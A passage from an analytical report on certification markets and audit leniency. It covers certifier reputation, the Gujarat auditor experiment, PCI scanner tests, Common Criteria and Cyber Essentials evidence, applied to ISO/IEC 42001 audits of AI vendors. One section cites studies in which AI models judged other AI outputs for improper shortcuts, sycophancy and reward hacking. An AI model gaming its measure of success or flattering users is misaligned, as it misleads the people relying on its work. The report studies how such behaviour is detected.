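Reputation can even encourage leniency without any bribe. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) assumes that sellers pay a fixed fee in advance, so a certifier's profit depends on how many apply. Good sellers want an accurate certifier. Weak sellers want one accurate enough to attract good sellers, but not so accurate that it rejects weak ones. Profit is therefore highest when the certifier has a middling reputation for accuracy, and a monopoly certifier known for high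 accuracy may relax its standards to win back weak sellers.

They view competition more favourably than Strausz does. When each seller uses a single certifier, good sellers choose the more reputable one and weak sellers follow them, so certifiers have to compete on accuracy. AI vendors seldom need a second ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so this result could apply to them, but only if buyers know which certifiers are accurate.

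### Choosing a lenient certifier

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) models a seller choosing among certifiers that differ in how far they favour sellers over users. A tough certifier is less likely to endorse a product, but its endorsement persuades more users. In the model, sellers with more attractive products choose friendlier certifiers because they need less help persuading users. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) reports a corresponding pattern in data, where better standards tended to come from organisations friendlier to their sponsors. Those organisations write technical standards and do not audit companies, so the finding applies only loosely to certifiers that do.

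The trade-off exists only if users can tell a tough certifier from a friendly one. If employers treat all ISO/IEC 42001 certificates alike, Larkfield gains nothing by choosing a tough certifier and would do best with whichever one is cheapest and most likely to pass it.

Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, describes this happening in security evaluation. Under an early American scheme known as the Orange Book, the government evaluated products that it would rely on itself. A later European scheme, and then the international Common Criteria, let vendors choose and pay commercial laboratories. This gave vendors a reason to look for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions, charged the least or finished soonest. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and found the result unsatisfactory in all of them. Disputed cases would be expected to include bad evaluations,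 so they show that the problem occurs but not how often. The Orange Book scheme was slow, however, and Anderson and Fuloria report that its evaluations often took two to three years.

### What accreditation changes

Accreditation can make leniency expensive. Let G be a certifier's extra profit from passing a careless client, D the chance that the accreditation body detects it, S the chance that it then imposes a serious sanction, and L the certifier's loss from that sanction. Leniency pays only if

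G > D × S × L

Suppose G is €10,000 and losing accreditation would cost the certifier €2 million. If the accreditation body withdraws accreditation in half the cases it detects, a detection rate above 1% is enough to deter leniency. If it withdraws accreditation in only 1 in 100 detected cases, it would have to detect more than half of all cases.

The Common Criteria had the same safeguard, because national authorities licensed the laboratories. Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, however many flaws were later found in products it had evaluated. They describe a dispute over digital tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours, where an English laboratory had approved a French design that the British government considered insecure. Challenging the evaluation would have undermined confidence in the whole licensing system, and the government let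 it stand. An accreditation body that exposes one of its own certifiers risks a similar loss of confidence in its accreditations.

An accreditation body loses a customer if it withdraws accreditation, since certifiers pay it fees. Its reputation suffers only if somebody traces a failure back to it. An investigator would have to connect an AI incident to a fault in the vendor's management system, that fault to an audit that should have found it, and the poor audit to weak supervision. If investigators make each connection one time in five, people will blame the accreditation body for one failure in 125. Barnett, in *Intermediaries Revisited*, a legal analysis of certification markets, observes that the lemons problem can move from the products to the certifiers when buyers can't judge the certifiers either. Adding accreditation bodies helps only if buyers or somebody else can judge them.

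Even an accreditation body that never withdraws an accreditation can limit some kinds of competition. It can check from the files that a certifier spent the required auditor days and sent qualified people, so certifiers cannot compete by cutting those. Checking how persistently an auditor questioned an evasive manager is much harder, so certifiers are likely to be lenient there instead. Using the earlier figures, if accreditation cut the share of careless vendors that get certified from 75% to 40%, the chance that a certificate holder is careful would rise from 52% to 67%.

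### The defence from reputation and liability

Defenders of private certification reply that no sensible certifier would risk decades of income to please one client. Barnett reports that American federal courts have dismissed fraud claims against outside auditors on this ground when there was no evidence that the auditor knew of the fraud. Andersen's collapse after Enron shows that auditors can suffer such losses, but the prospect of them did not prevent the failure.

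The defence works only if buyers find out about bad audits, connect them to the certifier and have a better certifier to turn to. Barnett doubts the last condition. Changing certifiers is costly and a new one needs years to build a reputation, so an established certifier can let its quality slip to just above the point where users would leave. The auditor must also care about the certifier's future, and one whose bonus depends on keeping a client may not.

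Legal liability could replace some of this missing pressure if injured people could successfully sue the certifier. But Barnett warns that expanding certifiers' liability can reduce their incentive to invest in accuracy. Anderson and Fuloria have more confidence in buyer liability. Owners of industrial plants pay for the damage if a control system fails, so they have good reason to demand reliable certificates. An employer that can be sued for discriminatory hiring has a similar reason to press Larkfield's certifier. A rejected applicant bears the harm but has no say in who audits the software.

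### Predictions that data could refute

| Prediction | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Vendors that merely claim alignment behave no better than similar vendors that claim nothing | Claimants have clearly fewer incidents |
| Certified vendors behave better than uncertified ones of the same size and history, if audits are strict | No difference, or a worse record among certified vendors |
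| Under lenient audits, that gap narrows as more buyers require certificates | The gap stays the same after certificates become a condition of sale |
| Auditors report more faults when the client neither chooses nor pays them, as an experiment in Gujarat, India, tested | Reports stay the same under the new arrangement |
| Clients leave strict certifiers for lenient ones | Clients of strict and lenient certifiers switch equally often |
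| Accreditation improves audits most where accreditation bodies impose sanctions | Accredited audits are equally good where sanctions never occur |
| Certifiers lose business after a public failure, if reputation disciplines them | Their clients stay and their fees hold up |

The models disagree about how competition affects certifiers' strictness, so data on this would help to choose between them. If certifiers are stricter where they have more rivals, that supports Bouvard and Levy. If they are more lenient, that fits both Strausz's account of shared income and Anderson's account of vendors looking for an easy evaluation. Records of which certifier each client left, and what the client's last audit had found, would help to separate those two explanations.

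## Experiments on auditors and certifying tests

Outsiders rarely know what a strict audit would have found, so they can't easily test whether auditors are lenient with clients who choose and pay them. To check auditors' findings, economists in India measured factories' pollution again after the auditors had left. Computer scientists in Virginia built an online shop with deliberate faults and paid security firms to certify it.

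### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

Under the ordinary arrangement, each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent their report to the plant and the regulator. The formal safeguards appeared strict. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

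Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but collecting and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. Audit arrangements stayed the same for 240 plants. For the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same spots, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.

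In the second year, auditors in the treatment group also earned more for accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the repeat readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Late that year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the control plants, whose auditors did not know anyone would check.

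The results for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, are the most striking. In the control group, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. Only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. The auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, but the repeat readings showed 59%. If plants had been running their equipment to pass narrowly, the repeat readings would have bunched below the limit too.

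Across all pollutants, control auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The treatment reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Some remained, since 39% of the treatment auditors' particulate readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups at once, which let Duflo and colleagues compare each firm with itself. Auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a treatment plant than at a control plant, so the difference did not come simply from better auditors taking the better-paid work.

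### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured the plants' emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network J-PAL, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants combined, which does not show this difference.

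The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement, probably because they risked the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

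A few control plants with extremely high readings also make the estimate larger. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it, to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers think the extreme readings are genuine, because the same plants had a history of violations. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, under assumptions they call strong.

### Which part of the reform worked

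The experiment shows that the package made auditors more truthful, but not how much each part contributed. At every treatment plant, auditors were randomly assigned and paid from a common pool, and readings were repeated as a check. The sample was too small to test these changes separately. The result supports the prediction that auditors report more faults when clients neither choose nor pay them. However, the checks and a fee nearly twice the usual amount may also have contributed to the improvement.

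The accuracy bonus began a year later than the other changes, so its effect is easier to isolate. Reported pollution in the treatment group had been drifting down, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while reports in the control group stayed flat. Paying for accuracy probably helped, but nobody randomised who got the bonus, so another change at the start of that year could have caused the jump. There is also tentative evidence that checks work by themselves, since auditors reported more accurately at control plants if one of their clients had recently had a repeat visit.

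The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor could accept a higher fee and still invent the readings. Checks would achieve less if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still attract clients.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and plants pay a fixed fee. 3ie, which funded the evaluation, says the new guidelines also provide for checks on auditors' work. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require random assignment. But the rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks, and leave fees to later guidelines. A company might therefore still be able to choose its auditor for some audits, depending on how the ministry interprets the rules.

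### Certifying a faulty online shop

Visa, Mastercard and three other card brands formed the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards. Banks require merchants to show that they comply. Only large merchants, broadly those with more than a million card transactions a year, may need an on-site audit. Most others rely on questionnaires and remote scans.

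In a self-assessment questionnaire, the merchant answers closed questions about its own security. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) examined the most comprehensive version for merchants, which has 340 questions. A scanner could check the answers to only 31, so a bank has to take the merchant's word for most of the rest.

An approved scanning vendor probes a merchant's internet-facing systems, such as web servers, from outside (PCI Security Standards Council, *ASV Resource Guide*, 2024). To be approved, a vendor pays a fee and passes a test on a website that the council supervises. The merchant then chooses and pays the vendor, much as Larkfield would choose and pay an accredited certifier.

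The researchers built their shop, BuggyCart, from real shop software and planted 35 faults in it, 29 of which a remote scan could in principle detect. They ordered scans from six services as ordinary customers. After each scan, they fixed only what the service required and then requested another, until the service certified the shop.

| Service | Approved by the council? | Price | Faults detected, out of 29 | Faults left when certified |
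|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |
| Scanner 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |

All six scanning services certified a shop that still had serious faults. Scanners 1 and 4 use the same scanning system, so there are only five independent results, although Scanner 1 cost six times as much as Scanner 4. The two unapproved services left the most faults in place, but Rahaman and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion from two cases.

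The scanners missed some faults and let others pass after detecting them. None detected that the shop sent login details unencrypted, or that an attacker could slip database commands into its login forms. All six detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, but only Scanners 2 and 5 required a fix, even though the council's guidelines call for automatic failure.

Better technology might catch the faults that the scanners missed, but certifying a shop with a known must-fix fault is closer to the leniency that economists predict when clients can switch certifiers. The test does not prove that the scanning companies were lenient to keep clients, because they all worked under the same kind of contract. It also left out on-site assessors, whose interviews and file checks are closer to an AI management-system audit.

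The council told the researchers that it keeps changing its own test site so that vendors cannot learn the answers, and that it warns or removes vendors after feedback from customers. Customer feedback is a poor way to catch leniency, though, because a merchant that passes easily has little reason to complain.

### Live shops, and changes since 2019

In May 2019 the researchers also checked 1,203 live websites that took card payments. They used a lighter tool with 17 tests, chosen to avoid disrupting a working shop. It found at least one must-fix fault on 86% of the sites, and a manual check of the results for 100 sites found only one false alarm. The most common fault, on 63% of sites, was loading external scripts without checking them for tampering. Fourteen percent of sites did not redirect visitors to an encrypted connection.

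The 86% figure is weaker evidence about certification than the BuggyCart results. Because banks require proof of compliance, the researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, but they did not check. Some sites may never have needed one. Merchants that outsource all their card handling can use a shorter form, questionnaire A, and according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Resource Guide Vulnerability Scans and Approved Scanning Vendors*, that form did not include the scans until version 4 of the standard. Faults could also have appeared after a site's last scan.

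Online merchants that use questionnaire A now need a passing scan at least every three months. The council added this requirement because breaches were hitting such merchants "at alarming rates". *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A* (Malone, 2025) explains that the council also removed two new requirements on payment-page security from the questionnaire, though not from the standard itself, after merchants and others in the industry found them complex. Since 31 March 2025, merchants have instead had to confirm themselves that their sites are not susceptible to script attacks. Because of the scans, these merchants still face more outside checking than they did in 2019.

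### How AI audits compare with the Gujarat reforms

| Gujarat experiment | Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 audits |
|---|---|
| An outsider assigns the auditor at random | Absent: the client chooses the certifier |
| A central pool pays a flat fee that covers the work | Absent: the client pays, although rules on audit time limit how far certifiers can cut the work |
| A second team repeats a random share of the readings without warning | Partly present: accreditation assessors read files and watch some audits, but the rules do not provide for repeating an audit |
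| Auditors earn more for accurate reports | Absent: accreditation bodies can punish certifiers but do not pay them for accuracy |

The AI rules look more like Gujarat's old system, which also relied on qualifications, renewals and the threat of losing certification. Accreditation involves more supervision than that system did, since Gujarat's regulator treated its review of audit reports mostly as a formality. Large certifiers also have more reputation to lose than a small local audit firm. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to trust rules on competence and independence when the client still hires the auditor.

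Some proposals for AI go further than the current rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a plan for outside audits of leading AI companies, calls for standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for favourable auditors. It also calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships.

Random assignment of certifiers would be feasible for ISO/IEC 42001. An accreditation body could assign Larkfield a certifier for a full three-year cycle, which would give the auditors time to learn the business. Headcount and role already determine the number of auditor days, so a pooled fee would only need a fixed daily rate. The main obstacle is that the standard is voluntary. Gujarat could close a plant that refused an audit, but a vendor that disliked its assigned certifier could buy an unaccredited certificate or go without certification.

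More truthful audits might also change behaviour less at AI companies than they did at plants in Gujarat, where the reports went to a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. Larkfield's audit report goes to Larkfield itself, and its customers normally see only the certificate.

### Can anyone measure good governance?

One objection to applying Gujarat's lesson to AI governance is that auditors can measure a chimney's emissions but have no equivalent reading for a management system. This objection is weaker for random assignment and pooled payment, which do not require a measurement, than for repeat checks and accuracy bonuses.

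Much of what an AI auditor examines is still factual, so a second team could check it by counting how many of Larkfield's 12 releases have a signed validation report, or by rerunning a fairness test on the same data. Pollution readings were also an imperfect benchmark, because emissions can change between two visits. The bonus formula therefore averaged the differences across pollutants rather than treating any single mismatch as proof of a false report.

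The objection is sound for questions of judgement, such as whether an impact assessment considered everyone the software might harm. If an auditor's bonus depended on matching a second auditor, she would do best to guess what the other would write. Planted faults avoid this problem because the experimenter decides in advance what a good audit should find. But the open database on BuggyCart showed that certification can be lax even when faults are measurable.

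### Would two auditors reach the same verdict?

If competent auditors disagree about a company, whether it gets certified depends partly on which of them it hired. No published experiment appears to have given several human auditors the same AI system or AI management system and compared their findings. The closest recent studies use AI models as auditors.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three models checked the same 300 AI-written solutions to science problems for improper shortcuts. GPT-5.2 flagged 46% of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each flagged about 26%. All three flagged the same 22%. A client free to choose among auditors that differ this much would have a reason to avoid the strictest.

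In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three other models scored the same automated audit sessions for harmful compliance, sycophancy and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success). Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.63 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The scores were therefore far from random but still depended on which model was judging.

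Raw agreement can mislead. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which planted errors in astrophysics papers, gives the example of two reviewers that catch 80% and 91% of numerical errors. Even if their successes are unrelated, they will get the same result on about 75% of the errors:

0.80 × 0.91 + 0.20 × 0.09 ≈ 0.75

Such a pair is useful because together they would miss only about 2% of the errors. Close agreement, however, can come from shared blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes. Similarly, all six card scanners made the same mistake about the unencrypted login page.

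These results show how to measure agreement, but they are a poor guide to how often human auditors disagree. The models judged written material and did not interview evasive managers or risk losing a client.

### An experiment with human auditors

Researchers could set up a fictitious company like Larkfield, with working software, a full set of records and actors as staff. They would plant perhaps 20 faults, ranging from a missing validation report to a fairness test on the wrong population, and have experts agree beforehand which ones were major. Thirty teams from accredited certifiers would audit the company separately. At 8.5 auditor days each, as for Larkfield, the audits would take 255 auditor days. A few teams would get a version without the planted faults, to check for false alarms.

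Half the teams would work under the usual arrangement, in which the client pays them and decides whether to keep them. The other half would know that an outsider had assigned them and would pay them a fixed fee. If the second half reported more of the planted faults, the difference would be due to how the teams were chosen and paid. The Gujarat experiment could not separate that effect from the effect of repeat checks.

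To measure agreement, the researchers would compare each pair of teams fault by fault. Suppose two teams each find 80% of the faults. By chance they would get the same result on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually get the same result on 84%, their agreement beyond chance is

(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

or half of what was possible. Two equally strict teams could still disagree because they sampled different files. Giving some teams identical samples would separate bad luck from differences in judgement.

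The auditors would also have to believe that the company was real, or they would be as careful as they are in front of an accreditation assessor. The card scanners did not pose this problem because they were automated. Accreditation bodies could require certifiers to agree, as a condition of accreditation, that an occasional client will be fictitious, without telling them which one.

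## Security certificates compared with vulnerabilities and breaches

Nobody has run an experiment that assigns certification to companies at random, either for AI or for information security. Most of the evidence on security certificates comes from researchers, insurers and certifiers who counted flaws or breaches among existing certificate holders and compared them with whatever other group was available. Companies choose whether to get certified, and attackers choose their targets, so a difference between the groups can have causes other than certification.

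### Common Criteria and FIPS 140

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smartcards. The vendor writes a document called a security target, which lists the product's security functions and identifies the parts of the product that the evaluation covers. An accredited laboratory then examines the product against that document, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work. Traditionally, each product has an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7. A higher level requires more design documents, testing and analysis, but not more security functions. Evaluations take months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

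FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and stores keys. It has four levels, and a module at the highest level must detect and respond to tampering. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and American and Canadian government agencies validate the results.

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) compared Common Criteria certificates with known vulnerabilities. They collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates, then searched for each product in the catalogue of product names used by the US National Vulnerability Database. A match required the same manufacturer, a compatible version number and a similar name. A program then assigned each matched product every vulnerability listed for its catalogue entry. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% of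 the matches were correct.

The program could match only 684 of the 5,356 certificates to any catalogue entry. It found at least one known vulnerability for 362 of them, which is more than half of the matched certificates and about 7% of all certificates. Of all the vulnerabilities it found, 59% became public after certification. The other 41% were public beforehand, though the vendor may already have fixed some of them or left the affected part out of the evaluation.

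Janovsky and colleagues tested whether stricter evaluation was associated with fewer flaws. They counted only vulnerabilities published while a certificate was valid, and left out smartcards, whose makers rarely report flaws to the database. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative value means that products with stricter requirements tended to have fewer or less severe vulnerabilities.

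| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Tracking of versions and changes | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Procedures for fixing flaws | +0.06 | +0.14 |

The overall level has practically no relationship with the number of vulnerabilities. Its correlation with severity is clearer but accounts for only about 8% of the variation in ranks, so the researchers are generous in calling it "strong". Only products with at least one known vulnerability have an average severity, and the reported p-value implies that there were roughly 180 such products.

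Janovsky and colleagues tested only for negative associations, though they report finding no positive one. Their p-value of 0.994 for the number of vulnerabilities, in the last row of the table, implies that a test for a positive association would have given 0.006, below their threshold of 0.01. Vendors with better procedures for fixing flaws had slightly more known flaws, probably because they also find and publish more of them.

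The study found that certified products have much the same kinds of programming error as open-source software, with buffer overflows the most common. It has no uncertified comparison group, so it cannot show whether certification makes products safer. Even the link between certification level and vulnerability severity could be a selection effect, if vendors seek high levels mainly for simple products with fewer places for serious faults.

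It also found that certificates are slow to reflect known vulnerabilities. One vendor took three years to issue an update for three vulnerabilities that were public before its product was certified. Of 43 certificates that ended within a year, only two belonged to products with a known vulnerability, so vendors and authorities seem to end certificates early mostly for other reasons.

There is no comparable analysis of levels and flaws for FIPS 140, because Janovsky and colleagues collected the documents but did not include them in this part of their study. Cohney, Green and Heninger came closest in *Practical state recovery attacks against legacy RNG implementations* (2018). They read the public certification documents of hundreds of products that used an old random-number generator. Twelve of these documents described a secret key fixed in the product's code, which could let an attacker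 who extracted it predict the generator's output. The laboratories had passed these products even though the documents described the weakness. The study had no comparison group, so it shows only that a validated module can have a serious fault that is visible in its public documents.

### Nine ways an evaluation can go wrong

*SoK* (Patel, 2026) classifies evaluation failures and helps to explain why a product can pass evaluation and still be insecure. Patel drew on experience at an accredited American laboratory and on public certification records.

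| Where it goes wrong | Typical failure | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The vendor includes parts it cannot document, or excludes parts customers rely on | Delay, or a certificate that covers too little |
| Choice of requirements | The product lacks a mandatory feature | Delay |
| Claims about the product | The vendor lists twelve encryption options and the product offers nine | Delay while the vendor corrects the claim |
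| Evidence | Documents describe what the product is for instead of how its interfaces work | Repeated revisions |
| Cryptography | The vendor cannot explain a component it bought from someone else | Long delay |
| Functional tests | Evaluators test most thoroughly where testing is easiest | Uneven assurance that buyers cannot see |
| Vulnerability analysis | Evaluators search public sources and try only limited attacks | Unknown flaws remain |
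| Instructions | The manual does not lead customers to the certified settings | Customers run a configuration nobody evaluated |
| Changes after certification | The vendor issues patches and customers alter settings | The certificate describes an old product |

Four of the nine failures mainly waste time and money, but the other five can leave a buyer with a valid certificate and a false idea of what it covers. Janovsky and colleagues cite a network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could reach its local network. The United States has since dropped assurance levels and evaluates every product in a category against the same requirements. This makes certificates easier to compare but does not solve the problem of changes made after certification. A customer who installs a security patch may no longer be running the certified version, but waiting for the vendor to update the certificate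 means running software with a known flaw.

Patel's evidence comes from one evaluator at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021 and includes no failure rates. The classification is useful for ISO/IEC 42001 mainly as a list of things to look for, such as auditors who examine whatever is easiest. Patel considers it an open problem what a security requirement for a machine-learning component should state, since evaluators cannot list everything a learned model might do.

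### ISO/IEC 27001 and breaches

ISO/IEC 27001 is the standard most closely related to ISO/IEC 42001, so evidence on whether it prevents breaches would be more useful here than evidence about firewalls, but there is hardly any. Researchers have mostly studied whether certified companies earn higher profits or see their share prices rise, and a certificate can win contracts without preventing any attacks. No published study appears to have compared breaches at certified companies with breaches at similar uncertified ones.

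The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) is a partial substitute because it covers many of the same medium-sized and large businesses and larger charities more than once. Respondents say whether they adhere to ISO/IEC 27001 or to either level of Cyber Essentials, a British scheme built on five basic technical controls, but the survey does not check whether they hold certificates. The analysts grouped organisations by what had happened to them before the first interview, then compared what they had adopted or dropped by the second. A figure above 1 means that adoption outpaced abandonment.

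| Experience before the first interview | Any of the three standards | All five Cyber Essentials controls |
|---|---|---|
| No incident | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Incident without harm | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Incident that caused harm or disruption | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Organisations that had suffered a harmful incident were the most likely to put all five controls in place afterwards. A researcher who surveyed them only once might find that companies with good controls had a worse history of incidents and conclude that the controls had failed, when the incidents had led companies to adopt them. Adherence to the standards hardly differed between the three groups. The analysts combined the standards for this comparison, so the result is not specific to ISO/IEC 27001. It also concerns what makes organisations adopt standards, not whether the standards protect them.

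Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the British government, surveyed a small sample of 53 organisations that had ISO/IEC 27001 certification but not Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the scheme's five basic controls. This is possible because ISO/IEC 27001, like ISO/IEC 42001, lets a company choose its own controls and limit the scope.

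### Cyber Essentials with and without a test

Cyber Essentials requires every applicant to have the same five controls: firewalls, secure settings, restricted user access, malware protection and prompt security updates. At the basic level, the applicant completes a questionnaire, a board member signs it, and a certification body reviews the answers. At the Plus level, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. The basic certificate therefore falls between a self-declaration and a full audit, because an outsider reviews the answers but does not inspect the systems. In the year to February 2024, 31,294 organisations were certified, and 9,905 of them also had Plus.

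Both levels require the same controls, so comparing their breach rates would be a good way to find out what independent testing adds, but the government evaluation does not make this comparison. It does profile the lighting manufacturer Marl International, which thought during its self-assessment that it already met about 90% of the requirements. The Plus assessor then found things that "weren't quite right", and the company fixed them. This is a treatment effect at one company from a test that the basic level does not include.

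For the main evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. It asked about attitudes rather than successful attacks, because many organisations never experience a successful attack and those that do may not admit it. Among certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 91% said the scheme had increased their confidence that they were protected. But organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their own security, so confidence is a poor measure of protection.

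Certificate holders also rated how far they would have adopted the controls without the scheme, with averages from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. Taken literally, those ratings suggest that certification changed little and that most of any difference in security is a selection effect. The evaluators suspect that respondents overestimated their diligence. One large company's account supports that suspicion. It said Cyber Essentials had drawn attention to 500 to 600 machines near the end of their supported life that nobody would otherwise have been watching.

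The sample probably over-represents satisfied customers, since the certification bodies distributed most of the invitations. Only 6% of the never-certified organisations contacted by phone took part. The evaluators did not match the two groups in detail, so even a measured difference in breaches would have been hard to interpret.

The evidence for the controls is better than the evidence for the certificate. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, in which the five controls mitigated 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. In a later study of 20 small and medium-sized companies, the controls fully mitigated 69% of 137 vulnerabilities and partly mitigated another 29%. These figures apply only if a company has the controls in place, and at the basic level the evidence for that is largely the company's own answers.

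### The 92% insurance figure

In an October 2024 speech, the UK cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, said the government could now prove that Cyber Essentials improves security, because certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. An earlier version of the figure, based on claims in 2022, was 80%.

The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification, according to Anne W's *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, written for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the agency behind the scheme. IASME, which runs the scheme for the NCSC, explains in *Cyber Liability Insurance* that a company must be based in the UK, have a turnover below £20 million and certify its whole organisation to qualify. The policy pays up to £25,000. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 76% of certificate holders with fewer than ten staff had qualified and opted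 in, compared with 10% of those with 250 or more. The insured group therefore consists mostly of small companies, and the figure is weak evidence about large ones.

The 80% version compares certified organisations with organisations that had the same policy but no certificate. Using the same policy is sensible, since different policies cover different losses. The difficulty is that the two groups got it in different ways. Certified companies get the cover free, while the others presumably bought it, perhaps because they expected trouble. A company that has paid for a policy is also more likely to remember it when something goes wrong.

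As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 companies that bought insurance and 1,000 certified companies have 20 incidents per group. The buyers claim for 15, but the certified companies claim for only three because some have forgotten their free policy and others use a larger one they already had. The certified companies then make 80% fewer claims despite having the same number of incidents.

Claiming habits probably do not explain the whole gap, and research on the controls gives some reason to expect fewer successful attacks. But the figure was published without the number of policies, the number of claims or any adjustment for size and industry, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rise from 80% to 92% reflects better security or a handful of claims. The figure also mixes the effect of certification with existing differences between organisations that choose to certify and those that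 do not, and it does not separate basic certificates from Plus.

An NCSC brochure also overstates the claim by applying the 92% to companies "with the Cyber Essentials controls in place", although the insurer's data concern certificates. Critics can overstate the opposite case. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* contrasted the government's celebration with record levels of cyber attacks, but it also reported that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations were certified. With so few certified, even a very effective scheme would hardly change the national total.

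### TRUSTe and a stricter privacy seal

TRUSTe was an American company that let websites display its seal if they met its privacy requirements. Benjamin Edelman, an economist then at Harvard, examined its clients in *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results* (2011). He checked which of more than half a million websites visited by an internet provider's customers had the seal.

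Edelman used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a web-safety service that he advised, to decide which sites were untrustworthy. Its automated testers downloaded programs from each site and checked them for spyware and other unwanted software. They also entered a new email address in each site's forms and counted the junk mail it received.

About 5% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with about 2.5% of the others, so visitors had reason to trust a site less if it displayed the seal. One innocent explanation is that operators of simple sites with no forms or downloads have little need for a privacy seal and little opportunity to misbehave. But the difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites.

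He also looked at BBBOnline, a privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, which was stricter about whom it accepted. Its sites were slightly more trustworthy than the average site. The contrast fits the signalling theory described earlier. An easily obtained seal is worth most to sites that visitors would otherwise distrust, so many of these sites will apply unless the certifier turns them away.

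Among the security schemes, TRUSTe shows the clearest selection effect, and it is an adverse one, because less trustworthy sites were more likely to hold the seal. Edelman did not follow sites before and after they got the seal, so his figures do not show whether TRUSTe changed their behaviour. SiteAdvisor's tests also measured something slightly different from what TRUSTe certified. A site could send a lot of marketing email and still follow its own privacy policy, if the policy disclosed this.

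In November 2014, TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had failed to carry out promised annual reviews in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. The case shows that a well-known certifier could skip reviews for years while its clients kept displaying its seal, though it does not show that the unreviewed sites misused anyone's data.

### HITRUST's own breach rate

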